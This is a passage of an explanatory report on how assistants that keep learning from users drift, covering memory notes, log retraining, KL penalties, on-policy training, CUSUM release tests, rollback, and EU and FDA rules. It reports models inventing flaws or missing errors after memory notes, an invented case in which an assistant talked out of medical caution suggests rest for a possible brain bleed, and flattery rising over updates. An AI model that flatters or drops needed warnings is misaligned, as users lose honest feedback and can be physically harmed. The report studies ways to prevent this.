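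Other notes changed the models' judgement. Opus 4.7 reported nonexistent flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%, after users who had suffered from careless feedback asked for rigour. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29% of errors in mathematical solutions, up from 22%, after users in distress asked for kindness.

Developers have to test a model with its written memory loaded, because reading the memory isn't enough to tell how much harm it will do. The usual defence of written memory is that people can inspect it, as with the entries in GRACE's codebook. In this study, a judge rated 93% of the permission notes as broader than what the user had said, including one which recorded that the user "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But how broad a note was didn't reliably predict how much harm it did. Storing the user's exact words didn't solve the problem either. With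 a raw transcript instead of a note, the two models still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases.

The drop after users' retractions shows that editing works if someone knows what to correct. Deletion restores the model's future behaviour, but it can't recall a payment or undo the effects of advice that someone has already followed. Drift is therefore easier to reverse when the weights are frozen, but it can still cause harm.

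### Talking an assistant out of medical caution

In an invented case, a man with migraines asks his assistant about painkillers, and it tells him to see a doctor. He has already seen one, so he asks it to stop repeating that advice. The request is reasonable, but the assistant records that he doesn't want to be told to see a doctor, without mentioning migraines.

Some weeks later, he remarks that his headaches always pass on their own. The assistant warns him that a new kind of headache could be different, but the memory system stores only his remark. He later praises short answers without warnings and says he knows his own body. Then he has a sudden headache, far worse than any before, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain and calls for emergency care. Retrieval by similarity finds the notes about headaches, and the assistant suggests a dark room and his usual tablet.

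Suppose that without notes the assistant would recommend emergency care 95% of the time, and that each note lowers the log-odds by 1. After one note the rate is 87%, and after five it is 11%:

| Notes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends emergency care | 95% | 87% | 72% | 49% | 26% | 11% |

The numbers are invented, and none of these studies followed a user who wore down an assistant's medical caution over months. However, there is evidence for some of the steps. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave models truthful, harmless memories of a user and then sent harmful requests. In the medical category, GPT-4o gave harmful answers 8% of the time without memory and 15 to 20% with it, depending on the memory system. Across categories, the rate rose mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme, such as illness.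 The study used requests that a model should refuse, so it tested a related but different kind of caution.

The other two mechanisms could have the same effect. If the man's feedback repeatedly removes warnings from answers, a steering direction will point away from warnings, and the system will apply it to every subject. An adapter trained on his rewrites could learn the same habit. Neither mechanism would record the habit in a sentence that he could read and object to.

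### Whose judgment sets the limit

The man has a strong claim to decide for himself, because he bears the consequences, knows his history, and as an adult may ignore medical advice. But refusing advice is an informed choice only if he knows what he is refusing, and the assistant has stopped telling him about the danger. He agreed to several small changes, each sensible in its context, and nobody asked him whether he wanted their combined effect.

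The developer can compare outcomes across many users, which a single user can't, but it also has its own interests. Measuring approval gives a company a reason to drop unwelcome warnings, and fear of lawsuits gives it a reason to add useless ones. Doctors are better placed to judge which symptoms are emergencies, but a general rule can be wrong for a particular person, such as a dying patient who has decided against going back to hospital.

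The assistant should treat the man's wishes differently from his factual claims. He decides how long answers should be and whether he wants another reminder about migraines, but his dislike of warnings, however often he expresses it, is not evidence about whether a sudden, severe headache is dangerous. The developer should therefore use medical standards to decide which symptoms always prompt urgent advice, and check that the assistant still gives it with the man's notes loaded. The dying patient needs an exception, but it should come from one explicit decision, made after the assistant has stated the risk, and cover only that situation. The drawback is that some people who know the danger will hear about it again.

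## Ways to limit drift and order effects, and what they cost

Separate adapters and memories limit how many people a bad correction can affect, but users no longer benefit from each other's corrections. A developer who keeps a shared model can instead control the order of the corrections, the size of each update, the training data, and which versions go into service.

### Retraining from a log

The most direct remedy for order dependence is to save every correction in a log and periodically retrain from the reference model on the whole log in random order. The last group of users to arrive then has no special influence. When ten 0s and ten 1s reached the one-number model in two blocks, it ended at 0.65 or 0.23, depending on which block came last. If the developer shuffles the corrections, the model typically ends within 0.06 of 0.44.

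Shuffling also keeps a gradual change of subject from making a model forget its first task, as happened with a linear model. It doesn't prevent drift in a direction that most corrections share. If 70% of users ask for blunter answers, the retrained model will be blunter whatever order the corrections come in.

The main drawback of retraining from scratch on all corrections so far is the compute it takes. If the same number of corrections arrives each day, a developer who retrains daily for a year processes 1 + 2 + … + 365 = 66,795 days' worth of corrections, 183 times as many as if the model trained on each one once. Monthly retraining processes only 6.5 times as many, but users may wait a month to see any effect. To shorten the wait, the developer can make quick updates between retrainings, discarding those updates at the next retraining. Order then matters only among the corrections that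 have arrived since the last retraining.

A log also lets the developer set a limit per person before training and decide explicitly how much more a recent correction should count than an old one. If a user withdraws their data, the developer can delete it and retrain. This removes the data's direct influence, but the log still contains any reactions other people had to answers shaped by that user's corrections. The developer also has to store what everyone typed, which is itself a privacy risk.

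Old entries contain answers from earlier, often weaker versions of the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that a model can get worse by imitating those answers.

### Smaller steps and averaged versions

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, compared two settings for fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model to use software tools. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, the model gained 1.03 percentage points less on the new task but kept 9.27 points more on a set of earlier abilities. A developer who compared only the new-task scores would have chosen the setting that lost more of those abilities.

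Small steps can also prevent useful learning. On questions from the US bar exam, ordinary fine-tuning gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 points elsewhere. When Joshi and colleagues limited the loss to 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3.

Another option is to average the weights of several recent versions. If users vote 0 or 1 at random and the one-number model takes steps of 0.1, it fluctuates around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11. The average of its last 100 versions has a standard deviation of about 0.05, but lags about 50 corrections behind. Averaging reduces random movement but not drift, because if every version moves 0.001 in the same direction, the average does too.

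### Why a penalty needs a fixed reference

To limit drift itself, a developer can subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model moves away from a reference model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the new model favours answers that the reference model rarely gives. Let $r(x,y)$ be the reward and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. As Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Retaining by Doing*, the model with the best possible balance of reward and penalty is

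$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two answers, training therefore shifts the log-odds by the difference in their rewards divided by $\beta$. If the reference model is fixed, that is the whole change, however often the developer repeats the training. If each version becomes the reference for the next, every round adds the same shift again.

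Suppose the original model flatters the user 5% of the time and is frank otherwise. If flattery earns 1 point more than frankness and $\beta$ is 2, each shift is 0.5. The table shows how often the model flatters.

| Penalty measured from | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original version | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| The previous version | 8% | 39% | 89% | 99.9% |

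In each round, the model diverges from its previous version by at most about 0.03, but its divergence from the original reaches 3.0 by the twentieth round. A penalty measured against the previous version therefore limits only how fast the model drifts. The increasing regularisation described for linear models has the same limitation.

A fixed reference also limits changes that users need, because the penalty applies equally to a new fact and a new habit of flattery. Suppose the reference model names a country's newly elected president once in a million answers, and the right name earns 1 point more reward than the old one. With a penalty weight of $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the odds of the right name by about 22,000, but the model still gives it only 2% of the time. With $\beta = 0.05$, the factor is 485 million and the model almost always gives the right name, but it would also learn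 flattery that earned the same reward. The reference model's faults persist too, as when distillation preserved Mistral's willingness to answer harmful requests.

A reasonable compromise is to replace the reference model rarely, and only after comparing the candidate with the original. In the flattery example, replacing it every quarter would let the rate reach 28% within a year. Replacing it every five hours would allow more than 1,700 shifts in the same period.

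A divergence penalty computed only on the requests that users are currently correcting does not directly protect answers on other subjects. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that a KL penalty on replayed older data, which is a form of distillation, prevents forgetting better than ordinary training on the same data.

### Training on the model's own answers

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the source of the training data affects forgetting. They trained four chat models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle. Then they measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the answers and they kept only the correct ones. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, a method that samples several answers from the current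 model and rewards each relative to the group's average.

The table shows the changes in percentage points for the two largest models. A negative loss is a small improvement.

| Model and task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
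| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Chen and colleagues concluded that GRPO forgot little because it trains on on-policy data, not because of its KL penalty. Without the penalty, GRPO showed a similar balance of gain and loss, except when the Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler reinforcement learning algorithm generally learned less but also forgot little.

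Training data can be slightly out of date and still limit forgetting. Supervised training caused severe forgetting even when it used the initial model's own correct answers, but it caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass. This is encouraging for deployed products, where users often react to a slightly outdated version of the model.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) offer an explanation in *RL's Razor*. Many tasks have several good solutions, and on-policy training favours those the model already tends to produce. Suppose a model answers a question wrongly 60% of the time, and gives the right answer B 30% of the time and another right answer, C, 10% of the time. If training rewards B and C equally, the model should end up giving B 75% of the time and C 25%, keeping their original ratio. Among all models that always answer correctly, this one is closest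 to the original, with a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$. If the model is instead trained on a supervised dataset that always gives C, it moves to C alone, at a divergence of $\log(1/0.1) = 2.30$. The paper proves that a standard form of reinforcement learning converges to the closest solution under certain conditions.

To test this, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping earlier abilities. Reinforcement learning left those abilities almost unchanged, while models trained with supervised fine-tuning lost more of them the more they learned. How far a model diverged from the original on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small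 image experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues also identified the correct labels closest to the original model's own answers. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so closeness to the original model seems to matter more than the algorithm.

Other results fit this rule less well. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026), a small study, compared two models that had drifted equally far by a simple measure based on the words they used. One had lost 17% of its earlier scores and the other 5%.

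Later work has confirmed that models forget little when trained with reinforcement learning. For instance, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that one family of reasoning models had lost almost none of their ability to follow instructions after such training. Researchers disagree about whether supervised training has to cause more forgetting. Joshi and colleagues revisited the worst case in the table, the loss of 38.5 points, and found supervised settings that matched reinforcement learning's gain with essentially no loss. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one test, but the model learned too little. Smaller batches, which give the model more updates per pass, may explain the different result.

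Joshi and colleagues also tuned an on-policy method called self-distillation fine-tuning. The model writes an answer, then trains toward the probabilities it would have produced with an expert's answer in its prompt. Kleine Buening and colleagues do much the same with a complaint in place of the expert's answer. When tuned for both gain and retention, self-distillation and ordinary fine-tuning performed about equally on science and tool use. On the bar exam, self-distillation gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, better on both counts than ordinary fine-tuning. A badly chosen learning rate also hurt it less. On-policy training therefore seems to provide a useful margin of safety, though it is not the only way to avoid forgetting. Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the results in *RL's Razor*, which compared the best of many settings, unless that search missed the gentler ones.

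*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts one continuation but the training text has another. Ignoring those tokens almost eliminated forgetting. But when a user corrects a confident mistake, the correction contains such tokens, so ignoring them could discard the corrections that matter most.

On-policy training suits ratings better than rewrites, because a rating applies to the model's own answer, while a rewrite is partly someone else's text. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) describes a way to bring such text closer to what the model would write. Logged data also becomes less on-policy with every model update. A developer could keep only the requests, have the current model answer them again and score the new answers with a reward model, but the reward model's errors would then affect the result.

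None of this protects against a reward that favours the wrong answers, as thumbs ratings may have done in OpenAI's sycophantic update.

### Making the starting model harder to damage

The methods so far work only if whoever does the later training uses them. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead prepare the model in advance. They look for a model $\pi$ that keeps its reward even after the worst change within a certain distance $\rho$:

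$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{Q:\;\mathrm{KL}(Q \| \pi)\,\le\,\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\,[\,r(y)\,]$$

Here $Q$ stands for any model that later fine-tuning might produce. The researchers show that they can replace this with an easier goal, maximising

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[e^{-r(y)/\lambda}\big]$$

where a smaller $\lambda$ prepares for larger changes. This formula gives extra weight to bad answers. A model that always earns 0.8 gets a value of 0.8. A model that earns 1 nine times out of ten and 0 otherwise has a higher average reward, 0.9, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ its value is only 0.45, because a modest change could make its rare failures common.

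In one experiment, the researchers trained models on mathematics and then fine-tuned them on code. Fine-tuning reduced accuracy on a mathematics test from 73.0% to 42.3% after ordinary GRPO training, but only to 64.5% after training with the robust version. Coding scores were almost identical. The 64.5% came from the best of seven values of $\lambda$, and the worst gave 44.5%. Models trained with the robust version to refuse harmful requests also kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on everyday instructions or mathematics.

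The protection has a limited range. In tests with 48 fine-tuning settings, most models stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token, and helpfulness collapsed beyond that point. Sabbaghi and colleagues studied only a single later round of training, and a long stream of updates could move a model out of that range. A developer would probably still need a penalty that keeps the model close to a fixed reference.

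### A release test that misses ten points

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's safety test had 240 harmful requests, and their Llama model complied with 5.8% of them before fine-tuning. If that is the true rate, the standard error of one test is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.058 \times 0.942}{240}} \approx 0.015$$

or 1.5 percentage points. For the difference between two versions, each tested on its own sample of 240 requests, it is about 2.1 points. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer would block a release only if the measured rate had risen by more than about 4.2 points.

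Now suppose every release raises the true rate by 1 point. A typical comparison with the previous version shows a rise of about 1 point and passes. Each comparison has only a 5 to 7% chance of raising an alarm, and the developer could easily dismiss an isolated alarm as bad luck. After ten releases the rate is 15.8%.

Testing both versions on the same requests reduces the noise, but one point is only two or three requests out of 240, too few to rule out chance. With separate samples, the test would need about 9,250 requests per version to detect a one-point rise 80% of the time. Running that many for each release is expensive when a product has several releases a day.

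Comparing each release with a fixed reference works better because the differences between releases add up. By the fifth release the rise is 5 points, about the smallest that 240 requests can detect. By the tenth it is 10 points, more than three standard errors.

A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, also uses the results of all the releases in between. It keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k\big)$$

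and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Here $x_t$ is the measured rate for release $t$, and $\mu_0$ is the reference model's rate, which the developer should measure on a much larger sample. The allowance $k$ keeps small fluctuations from adding up. The table shows the expected values with $\mu_0 = 5.8$, $k = 1$ and $h = 6$, all in percentage points and without noise.

| Release | True rate | Rise since last release | Rise since reference | CUSUM |
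|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.8% | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 9.8% | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 10.8% | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 15.8% | 1 | 10 | 45 |

The alarm comes at the fifth release. If nothing changes, a standard approximation gives about one false alarm per 1,000 releases, provided each release gets a fresh sample of requests. CUSUM helps most when the rate rises slightly and stays there. It detects a lasting 2-point rise after about seven releases on average, compared with about 16 for a limit on single results that has the same false alarm rate. But if the developer resets $\mu_0$ to the latest result after every release, the test can again miss slow drift.

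Joshi and colleagues found most of the forgetting in tests where the model had to write something, such as code, mathematics or a response to a harmful request. Scores on multiple-choice tests stayed comparatively stable, so a release test made up of such questions could miss much of the damage. A small set of tests may be enough, since three of their nine groups, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led them to choose the same training settings as all nine. Neither the loss on the new task nor the size of the weight changes could replace these tests, because neither distinguished destructive settings from harmless ones.

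### Rolling back

When a problem appears after release, the developer can restore an earlier version, provided they saved it. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a version every five hours would fill about 245 terabytes a year, though adapters take far less space.

Rollback works best after a sudden failure, as in the ChatGPT case, when the last good version is only days old. After slow drift, there may be no recent good version. In the ten-release example, going back one version removes only one point of the rise, while going back ten discards every useful correction made since then.

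Restoring earlier weights doesn't remove the harmful corrections from the log, so the next retraining may bring the problem back. Reactions to the faulty version are also suspect, because people were responding to answers that a normal version wouldn't have given. The developer therefore has to find the cause, remove or reweight the affected corrections, and train again from the last good version. Rollback also can't change what users have come to expect from the model.

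### Rules for systems that keep learning

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must do what they can to stop biased outputs from feeding back into the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops that remain. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, but a general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it learns from its users. The clause fits loops in which a model shapes its own feedback, but it doesn't mention the order of the data or require comparison with a fixed earlier version of the model.

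These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that models of a system already on the market by then can stay on sale without additional obligations as long as their design doesn't change. A product that keeps learning could lose this exemption if an update counts as a significant design change.

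A medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to sell a device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their expected impact.

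The previous version of the FDA's guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), lists example questions for manufacturers, such as what triggers retraining, how to keep out malicious data, how to avoid tuning a model to a reused test, whether updates go to every device or only to one hospital, and when to roll back. Another question is how the manufacturer will compare an updated device with earlier versions, "including the original version". Comparing with the original can reveal drift that a check against the last release misses.

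The guidance makes recommendations. A plan can cover only changes the manufacturer can specify in advance, and other changes may need a new application. A company that retrains a skin-lesion detector on new images can describe beforehand what will change, but this is much harder to do for an assistant that users may correct on any subject.
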